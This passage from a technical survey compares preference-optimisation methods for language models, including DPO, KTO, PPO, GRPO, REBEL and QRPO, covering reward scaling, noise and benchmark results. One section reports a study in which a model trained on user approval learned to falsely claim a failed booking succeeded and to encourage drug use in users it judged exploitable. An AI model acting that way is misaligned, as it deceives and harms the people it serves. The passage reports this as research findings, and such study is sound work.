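KTO beat DPO at both model sizes, and DPO made both models worse. But accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and KTO's gain on the larger model is three questions. Chen and colleagues say that the differences don't establish statistical significance, and that the experiment compares two whole training recipes, since the losses used different training examples. The labels came from checks on answers and evidence whose error rate is unknown, so label noise may have had little to do with the result.

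KTO also lowered the share of searches that the 27-billion-parameter model completed, from 84.5% to 73.5%, mostly because more of them ran out of time. Chen and colleagues used KTO to prepare the model for online policy-gradient training, which then raised completion to 94.0% and accuracy on the same questions to 75.5%.

### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce the kind of data KTO needs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to study what happens when users approve of bad answers. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used the new model in the next round. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety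 training.

Within a few rounds the model learned to do whatever earned approval. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, it encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use, in users who wanted support for them. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

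KTO's fading weight doesn't protect against wrong labels on freshly sampled outputs. The reference point is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, so fresh samples are centred on it, where the weight is largest. A mistaken thumbs-up for a lie the model has just produced is therefore weighted like an ordinary training example. Such examples become more common as the model lies more often.

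Williams and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO, so they expect it from any training method. They found similar results in preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate its own best-rated outputs. They also expect stronger optimisers to make the manipulation more effective, which matches the earlier finding that policy-gradient methods learn to trigger a verifier's mistakes. Their experiments used simulated users and didn't establish how often real users give ratings that reward manipulation.

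Changing the data helped only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, and in the booking task it stopped the model from falsely claiming success. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

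## Can rankings be used without a preference loss, and scores without a policy gradient?

DPO and KTO reduce scores to labels and fit the policy to those labels directly, instead of following a policy gradient as PPO does. Other methods make only one of these two changes. RiVER, the contest-programming method mentioned earlier, and ranking-based reward construction (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *RRC*, 2026) both feed ranks into a policy gradient. *REBEL* (2024) keeps the raw scores but replaces the policy gradient with regression on score differences. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) also uses regression, but on single scores.

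| What the trainer uses | Policy gradient | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | PPO, Pairwise PPO | REBEL, reward partitioning |
| Rankings | RiVER, ranking-based reward construction | DPO, KTO with labels from ranks, QRPO |

Multiplying every score by 100 does not affect the methods in the bottom row, because the order of the outputs stays the same. In the top row, it makes the multipliers or regression targets 100 times larger unless the trainer rescales the scores first. GRPO falls between the rows because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale, but an outlier can still distort the group. Protection against badly scaled scores therefore depends on how they are processed before they reach the loss, and ranking them works with either kind of loss.

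### Ranking programs on each test case

RiVER trains models on optimisation contests, where nobody may know the best solution but a checker can score any valid one. The policy writes 16 programs for a task, and the trainer runs all of them on the same 10 hidden test cases. On each case, the checker rejects programs that crash, run out of time or break the rules, and the trainer ranks the others by score. With $G$ programs in the group, a program with rank $r$ receives

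$$s=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if its output is invalid}\\ 1 & \text{if } r=1\\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{G-1-r}{G-3},\,0,\,1\right)-0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a group of 16, the first-ranked program gets 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.42, and so on down to −0.5 for the last two. Tied programs share their average rank, so two programs tied for first both have rank 1.5 and get 0.5. A program's advantage is its average $s$ over the 10 test cases, with no further standardising. If every program is valid and there are no ties, these rewards average only 0.03, so a baseline would change little.

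Lin and colleagues rank programs separately on each test case, which avoids the scale dominance described earlier. The extra reward for the winner addresses another problem, *frequency dominance*. Suppose that on one test case a single program scores 10, nine versions of a familiar method score 8, and six programs score 0. GRPO gives the best program the largest advantage, but the nine familiar ones together receive 5.3 times as much. With evenly spaced ranks they would receive 3 times as much, and with RiVER 1.7 times. GRPO's weighting is consistent with its goal, since making a method that scores 8 more common raises the average score. The winner's bonus shifts the goal from a high average towards the best program in each group.

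Lin and colleagues trained two models on 12 tasks from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest and tested them on ALE-Bench, which uses other tasks from the same contest series and gives a contest rating. They also tested the models on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on USACO, a set of olympiad problems. All three of these tests require a program to produce exactly the right output, and the table averages their results.

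| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B, contest rating | Qwen3-8B, exact tests | GLM-Z1-9B, contest rating | GLM-Z1-9B, exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Raw scores, averaged over test cases | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| 1 for the highest raw average, 0 for the rest | 926 | 48.4% | 915 | 45.0% |
| Scores normalised on each test case | 935 | 48.2% | 929 | 44.7% |
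| Evenly spaced ranks on each test case | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

RiVER did best in every column, but ranking explains only part of its lead. For Qwen3-8B, RiVER's rating is 84 points above the one for raw scores. Normalising scores within each test case adds 32 of those points, replacing the normalised scores with ranks adds 25, and the winner's bonus adds 27. For GLM-Z1-9B, the same steps add 43, 2 and 31 points. Removing differences in scale between test cases helped both models, but switching from normalised scores to ranks clearly helped only Qwen3-8B. The ratings have no error bars, so small differences between them mean little.

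Transfer to the exact tests depended on the winner's bonus. Training on evenly spaced ranks left Qwen3-8B no better than before and raised GLM-Z1-9B's average by about 1 point, while RiVER raised Qwen3-8B's average by 2.4 points and GLM-Z1-9B's by 3.5. Training on raw scores improved GLM-Z1-9B on all three exact tests but did not transfer for Qwen3-8B, although Lin and colleagues write that raw scores fail to transfer at all.

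On 8 of the 12 contest tasks, the best program RiVER found during training was better than the alternatives' best or was found sooner. On one task about connecting points, the models trained with raw scores and with RiVER both learned to group nearby points. The raw-score program chose points by their distance from a fixed starting point, while RiVER's repeatedly added the point nearest to the current group, which produced tighter groups and shorter connections.

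Ranking also preserves the ability of detailed scores to tell failed attempts apart, which right-or-wrong verdicts lack. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of groups, and with right-or-wrong rewards GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Lin and colleagues show that if $p_z$ is the probability that an attempt receives feedback $z$, all $G$ attempts in a group receive identical feedback with probability $\sum_z p_z^G$, which shrinks as the feedback becomes more varied.

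The drawback is that a program that wins by one point gets the same reward as one that wins by a thousand. Running a program gives the same score every time, so these experiments test resistance to bad scaling but not to random error.

### Counting wins against a noisy judge

Ranking-based reward construction is for judges whose verdicts can vary. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads two answers, often reasons about them in writing, and names the better one. GRPO requires a number for each answer, so developers commonly use the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. After written reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. In a related test, Wang and colleagues trained a judge to label single answers, and 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

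They replace the probability with a count of wins, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ set to 0.1. In one version, the judge compares the policy's eight sampled answers with one another. In the other, it compares each sampled answer with eight fixed *anchor* answers, which the reference model generated before training. GRPO then standardises the counts like any other reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts also reflect how much better one answer is than another, but this is doubtful when the sampled answers compete with one another. Eight answers in a consistent order always have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however much they differ in quality, and GRPO always converts these counts to the same evenly spaced advantages, from +1.53 to −1.53. Contradictory verdicts could bring the counts of similar answers closer together, but the full method first resolves contradictions into a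 single order, which makes the spacing even again. Comparing answers with anchors keeps more information because the gaps between rewards can differ. For example, two similar answers may both beat six anchors while a poor one beats none.

In the main experiment, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to reason before answering, and the judge was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

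| Reward used in training | One verdict per comparison | Majority of eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model's score | 33.2% | not applicable |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | not reported |
| Wins against the other samples | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 41.3% |

Majority voting helped less when the policy answered without reasoning first. It raised the win rate from 34.6% to 34.8% with the other samples as opponents but lowered it from 35.2% to 34.8% with anchors.

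Counting wins still did better when every method made the same number of queries to a smaller judge, so the gain doesn't come simply from asking more questions. Counting wins against the other samples reached 36.4%, and counting wins against anchors reached 35.8%. The probability method reached 32.8% with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. The experiment supports ranking when a judge compares answers better than it scores them, but it doesn't show what ranking would do for huge scores, because probabilities already lie between 0 and 1 and GRPO rescales them anyway.

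Anchors don't always reduce the number of comparisons. With eight sampled answers, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64. Using eight anchors takes fewer comparisons only when a group has more than 17 answers.

Scale matters again when a ranking is combined with another reward, because the developer must choose how much each counts. GRPO should cancel a constant multiplier such as $\alpha$, yet results got worse when $\alpha$ rose above 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large $\alpha$ amplifies noise. A likelier cause is that they add a separate reward of 1 for correct formatting before GRPO standardises the total. Seven wins are worth 0.7 at $\alpha=0.1$, less than the formatting reward, but 70 at $\alpha=10$, where formatting hardly counts.

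### Regression on score differences

REBEL keeps the size of the scores but drops the policy gradient. Under the closed-form optimum, the difference between two outputs' rewards equals the difference between their implied rewards. DPO uses only the sign of the reward difference. REBEL fits the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)-m_\theta\big)^2\Big]$$

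Here $m_\theta$ is DPO's margin, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ in place of the winner and the loser. A pair with scores of 9.0 and 2.0 has a target of 7, and a pair with scores of 5.1 and 5.0 has a target of 0.1.

REBEL needs no critic or ratio clipping. According to its paper, it matches and sometimes beats more complicated methods on language and image-generation tasks. In its original form, REBEL works in rounds. Each round collects new outputs, fits their score differences, and uses the resulting policy as the next reference model. Matrenok and colleagues show that $N$ such rounds with a coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimal policy as one round with $\beta/N$.

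Dropping the policy gradient doesn't remove the problem of scale. The gradient of REBEL's loss is

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)-m_\theta\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is zero at the start of training, so the weight is the raw score difference, as in the first step of Pairwise PPO. Multiplying every score by 100 therefore multiplies this first gradient by 100. Adam can offset much of that increase, but the target difference between the two log-ratios also grows by a factor of 100. At $\beta=0.1$, the target is 70 for a score difference of 7 and 7,000 for a score difference of 700.

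The ranges of $\beta$ that Matrenok and colleagues searched reflect this. For DPO, they searched from 0.01 to 0.1 on both chat and code. For REBEL, they searched from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ on chat, where the reward model's scores averaged between 0.12 and 0.20, and from $10^{-4}$ to 1 on code, where scores ran from 0 to 1.

REBEL handles zero-mean noise better than DPO does. A squared error is smallest at the average of its targets, and independent zero-mean errors leave the average score difference unchanged. Given enough data on similar outputs, REBEL can recover the true difference, whereas noisy labels shrink DPO's margin. An outlier does more harm to REBEL than to DPO, because the squared error has no limit. If typical score differences are about 5, a pair containing a mistaken score of 1,000 starts with about 200 times the usual gradient weight. *REBEL* lists other loss functions as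 an open question.

### Replacing a score by its quantile

Matrenok and colleagues wanted to train on single scored outputs. At the optimum, a single output's implied reward equals $R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, so they needed the value of $Z(x)$ itself. A trainer could try to estimate it by sampling outputs from the reference model and averaging $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a large number of samples $n$, the estimate of $\log Z(x)$ then has a standard deviation of about

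$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, bringing this down to 1 takes $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, hence the earlier figure of around $10^{40}$. It takes so many because most of $Z(x)$ comes from outputs about 10 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution produces a value that high less than once in $10^{23}$ draws, so any realistic sample misses them. Only the ratio $\sigma/\beta$ matters. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ were equal, 10 samples would give a standard deviation of about 0.4, but larger scores or a weaker KL penalty quickly make estimation impossible.

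QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization) avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its *quantile*, the share of reference-model outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The normalising sum is then an integral with an exact answer, the same for every prompt:

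$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

QRPO then fits each output's implied reward, written $\hat r_\theta$, to its quantile $R_q$ minus the constant $\beta\log Z_q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z_q-R_q(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z_q$ is about 0.77, so QRPO trains the model to raise the probability of outputs that beat more than 77% of the reference model's outputs and to lower the probability of the rest. The target probability is 10 times the reference probability for an output that beats all of them, and about one fifteenth of the reference probability for a median output.

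QRPO relies on ranks, because a quantile is a rank, although Matrenok and colleagues present it as a way to use absolute scores and it trains on one output at a time. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves every quantile unchanged, so an outlier's size has no effect. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed error, the reference model produces outputs with a mistaken reward of one million with probability $10^{-12}$. Under QRPO's optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$, that probability could rise to at most $10^{-11}$. Anchors in ranking-based reward construction measure nearly the same thing, since the share of reference-model answers that an answer beats is an estimate of its quantile. Ranking-based reward construction passes this number to GRPO, while QRPO uses it in a regression.

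Zero-mean noise in the scores pulls quantiles, like labels, towards the middle on average. Suppose true worth and scoring noise both have a standard deviation of 1. An output 2 standard deviations better than average has a true quantile of 0.98, but its noisy quantile averages only 0.88. At $\beta=0.1$, the corresponding target falls from 8 times the reference probability to about 3 times, whereas REBEL's average target would not shrink.

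A developer must still estimate each quantile from samples, but the error is manageable. For a true quantile $q$ and $n$ reference outputs, the estimate's standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is at most 0.16 with 10 outputs. The developer can also choose another function to apply to the quantile, for example to give the rewards a normal distribution, and $Z$ remains computable, but this doesn't restore the original gaps between scores. Quantiles also become less informative once the policy greatly outperforms the reference model, because nearly all its outputs then have quantiles near 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training.

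The experiments compared QRPO with DPO and REBEL, using 225 trained models per method. On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of about 100 test cases that a program passed, and the table gives the average pass rate after training. The other columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the Magpie-Air or UltraFeedback dataset.

| Method | LeetCode, Llama 8B | Magpie-Air, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Magpie-Air, Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B |
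|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| REBEL | 26.1% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 32.7% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO's lead over DPO on LeetCode is modest, with error margins of 1.0 and 1.4 points. On chat, QRPO won clearly with Llama but was close to or level with DPO with Mistral. SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, came within half a point of QRPO on both Mistral tests.

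Matrenok and colleagues attribute the LeetCode result to the information the other methods lose when they convert pass rates to preferences. That explanation applies to DPO, but REBEL uses the exact differences in pass rate and still did worse than DPO. Tuning may be partly responsible. They tried three values of $\beta$ for each method, but successive values differed by a factor of 100 for REBEL and only about 3 for DPO, so REBEL's best value was easier to miss. The comparison did not include PPO or GRPO.

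DPO's implied rewards rose with answer length, while QRPO's and REBEL's did not. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that reducing scores to preferences discards the reward model's built-in correction for length. But for the Llama models in this comparison, QRPO used only one reference output per prompt. A quantile based on one output can only be 0 or 1, so QRPO was also learning from a two-valued label, and losing the size of the scores can't fully explain DPO's length bias.

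More reference outputs improved QRPO when the training outputs came from the reference model itself. They made little difference when the training outputs came from a stronger model, because most of that model's outputs already beat nearly all the reference outputs. Training can be unstable even when the reward is bounded. At low values of $\beta$, the model improved quickly at first and later got sharply worse. The best chat results still came from values as low as 0.0003, at which QRPO trains the model to lower the probability of almost every output in the reference model's range.

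### Reward partitioning and added noise

Reward partitioning also trains on single scores, but it keeps their size and estimates the normalising sum from the dataset. An earlier method, DRO (Direct Reward Optimization), learns the sum with a second network, which Faye and colleagues found less stable. They instead compute

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

over the outputs $y_j$ that the dataset contains for a prompt, and regress each output's log-ratio on $r/\beta-\log\hat Z(x)$. They first standardise the rewards over the whole training set and set $\beta=1$, so reward partitioning doesn't face the original scale of the scores.

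Because the formula leaves out every output that isn't in the dataset, the target probabilities of the dataset's outputs for each prompt add up to 1, and the regression trains the policy to write nothing else. Suppose a prompt has four outputs with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the reference model gives each a probability of $e^{-100}$, which is plausible for a text of about a hundred tokens. Their target probabilities are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The target log-ratio is 99 for the best output and 97 for the worst. Taken literally, the formula mostly trains the policy to imitate all four outputs, and the rewards make only a small difference. The training code may have handled the probabilities differently.

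To test robustness, Faye and colleagues added Gaussian noise to UltraFeedback's rewards and trained six models. They used GPT-4o to compare these models with ones that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows win rates for four of the six.

| Model | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 81.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 86.2% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 82.1% |
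| Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.1% | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.7% |

The win rate fell by 4 to 5.5 points across the six models between no noise and the highest noise level. But all six scored higher with noise of 0.1 than with no noise, by up to 3.3 points. Small errors in the rewards shouldn't improve training, so the comparison is probably uncertain by at least a few points. Faye and colleagues don't specify whether they added the noise before or after standardising the rewards. Noise of 1.0 would equal the spread of the standardised rewards, but would be much milder on the original scale of 0 to 10.

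The experiment also didn't compare methods under noise. Faye and colleagues trained KTO and DRO only on clean rewards, and they didn't train PPO or GRPO at all. Other methods might therefore have lost more or less than the 4 to 5.5 points seen here. The noise was Gaussian with a mean of zero, so the test included neither extreme scores nor errors that always favour the same kind of output.

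## Which approach has done better in direct comparisons?

Neither policy-gradient nor preference-based methods have consistently done better. PPO beat DPO in two large comparisons in 2024, but PPO learned from freshly sampled outputs and DPO mostly from fixed ones. When later experiments gave DPO fresh outputs too, most of the gap closed on chat and mathematics. Comparisons with noisy rewards are harder to interpret. In a forecasting study, a policy-gradient method did best and DPO came second. In a study of tool use, KTO beat PPO by a very large margin, but PPO was learning from a reward model that gave high scores to bad outputs.

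### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on dialogue, safety and programming. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. They also tried *iterative DPO*, which samples new answers from the latest model, labels them with a reward model, trains on them and repeats. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

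The safety experiment shows how much DPO depends on its data. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness measured relative to a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs that were both safe or both unsafe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
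| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that DPO did badly at first because the dataset's answers differed from the model's own. Fine-tuning the model on answers like the dataset's helped, as did removing noisy pairs, and iterative DPO eventually produced a slightly safer model than PPO. But the PPO model was far more helpful and required none of these steps, so better data closed only part of the gap.

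One theoretical argument for PPO over DPO concerns outputs missing from the preference dataset. Suppose there are three possible outputs, the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so a policy that chooses the first output 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out.

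The example describes what DPO's loss permits. Actual training starts from the reference model and would never raise a probability of exactly zero. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data, while PPO kept such responses rare.

PPO's lead was largest in programming. The table gives results for Code Llama 34B. On APPS, a model counts as solving a problem if any of its five programs passes every test. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs, screens them on public tests and submits ten.

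| Training | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

DPO may have failed here because its training data was unfamiliar to the model. The CodeContests pairs came from the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs. On APPS, iterative DPO used the dataset's solution as the preferred program whenever all five of the model's programs failed. DPO therefore often trained the model on programs it would almost never write. Wrong labels can't explain the failure, because the unit tests were nearly perfect.

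PPO also benefited from careful tuning. The reward on APPS was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. With batches of 64, basic PPO cut the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

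Xu and colleagues say larger batches helped most, but in their own APPS results normalisation helped more at all three difficulty levels. These results are some of the more direct evidence that reward processing can determine whether PPO works on a language model. They don't isolate the effect of reward scale, because no run used a smaller reward and normalisation also subtracts the mean.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. DPO learned directly from the preference pairs, and PPO learned from a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher for every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7.

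| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety lead came almost entirely from one dataset, collected from volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other.

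The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's overall average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets. PPO's reward model mattered mainly for mathematics. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 53% to 58%, but the overall average by only 0.6 points.

### Fresh data or a different loss?

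Researchers also need to run a policy gradient on fixed data and DPO on fresh data to separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh data. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the former with an offline variant of PPO, which matched DPO on most models.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the training outputs. Offline DPO used only outputs from the starting model, while online DPO updated the copy after every training step. They compared both with GRPO, which was always online.

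A verifier marked mathematics answers right or wrong, and a reward model scored chat answers. DPO learned from the best and worst answers to each chat prompt, while GRPO used the raw scores minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The chat experiment therefore directly compared rankings with raw scores.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
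| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on mathematics, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on ArenaHard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the results by −0.6, −8 and +4 points. On all three tests, fresh data therefore mattered more than the choice of loss, and raw scores had no consistent advantage over rankings. The comparison covered only one base model, without deliberately rescaling the reward model's scores or adding noise to them.

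Fully fresh data may not be necessary. On mathematics, DPO scored 58.9 when the copy of the model generating its training outputs was updated only every 100 steps, which was as good as with fully fresh data. On chat, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so the model made about three passes over the same outputs between updates.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to give DPO more of the information that GRPO uses. On math problems, they paired every right answer with every wrong one instead of choosing one of each. In another test, they added GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference.

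Training on rankings could be unstable too. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, though less often with a larger value of Adam's constant $\varepsilon$. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. A larger $\varepsilon$ shrinks those steps. DPO bounds the weight of each pair, but Adam can still enlarge small, noisy gradients.

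These results suggest that much of PPO's advantage in the 2024 chat comparisons came from fresh data. They are weaker evidence about programming, where even iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

### Closing the gap with old data

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared online and offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions and measuring win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones. Online training therefore helped the preference-based methods, DPO and KTO, as well as GRPO, which is a policy-gradient method.

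They then made two changes to each loss:

1. **A moving reference model.** Every $k$ steps, the trainer copies the policy into the reference model just before updating the policy. With $k=1$, the reference model is always one step behind.
2. **Earlier clipping.** The trainer limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it. Tokens outside this range don't contribute to the gradient.

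With these changes, all three methods performed about as well on the old, fixed data as their ordinary online versions did on fresh data. Most of the improvement came from the moving reference model, but matching the online versions also required clipping. On fresh data, the changes helped only slightly.

Some of the online advantage may come from a looser penalty rather than from fresh data. In the online runs, Liu and colleagues reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of every round of sampling, while the reference model stayed fixed in ordinary offline training. Each reset removes the penalty for the distance the policy has already moved. As with REBEL's rounds, this has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

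Liu and colleagues divided the fixed outputs into quarters by the probability the starting model assigned to their tokens. Training on the least probable quarter, where the typical token probability was between about 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results, even with both changes. Old data seem to work best when they resemble what the model might have generated itself.

A test on mathematics gave similar results. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling new answers every 64 steps instead of every step while keeping the total number of answers the same. Performance fell significantly. The modified version closed the gap, matching fully online GRPO at 59.3% on MATH-500. Updating the reference model at every step made the reward collapse, so they updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

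Liu and colleagues explain the results with prospect theory, which also underlies KTO. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training works best when outputs follow the probabilities people perceive, and that fresh samples match those probabilities more closely than old samples do. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates this distortion.

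The argument assumes that people misjudge the probability of text in the same way as the probability of winning money, and Liu and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. Human perception also has no bearing on whether a mathematical answer is right, so the mathematics result fits the simpler explanation that both changes keep the policy close to a recent version of itself. That would stabilise training on old data however people perceive probability.

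The experiment can't show whether detailed scores are useful, because it tests different losses on nearly the same information. In the instruction-following runs, GRPO received two answers per prompt, the same number as DPO. If their scores differ by $d$, each is $d/2$ from the mean and the standard deviation is also $d/2$, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. GRPO, like DPO, therefore used only which answer scored higher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't use GRPO's full potential, but it kept the amount of training data equal across methods.

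### Forecasting with noisy outcomes

Forecasting adds noise to the reward itself because a good forecast can score badly by chance. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* compared four methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the answer contained no valid probability.

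The three policy-gradient methods were GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The first version of the paper tested the models on 3,300 questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give a score of 0.25.

| Method | Brier score | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
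|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.210 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.206 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| DPO | 0.205 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 4 |
| ReMax | 0.197 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |

ReMax was also the best of the four in the final version, which used 1,265 test questions. It scored 0.199 (95% interval 0.187 to 0.211). DPO's result falls between those of the policy-gradient methods, so the study doesn't support a general claim about either family.

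DPO's training also differed in using fixed outputs, a learning rate five to ten times as high, and four passes over the data. The paper warns that repeated passes cause severe overfitting in online training, because the model learns the outcomes of past questions. DPO might have done better with fresh outputs and a single pass. ReMax's learning rate was twice GRPO's, so its lead may not come entirely from its baseline.

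Dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts more extreme. Without other safeguards, standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the policy samples forecasts of 5% and 30%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 5% | Reward for 30% | Lead of the 5% forecast |
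|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 70% | −0.0025 | −0.09 | +0.0875 |
| Event happens | 30% | −0.9025 | −0.49 | −0.4125 |

On average, the 5% forecast scores 0.0625 lower than the honest one. It wins more often, but its rare losses are much larger. In a group of two, GRPO's division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The 5% forecast then has an average advantage of

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=+0.4$$

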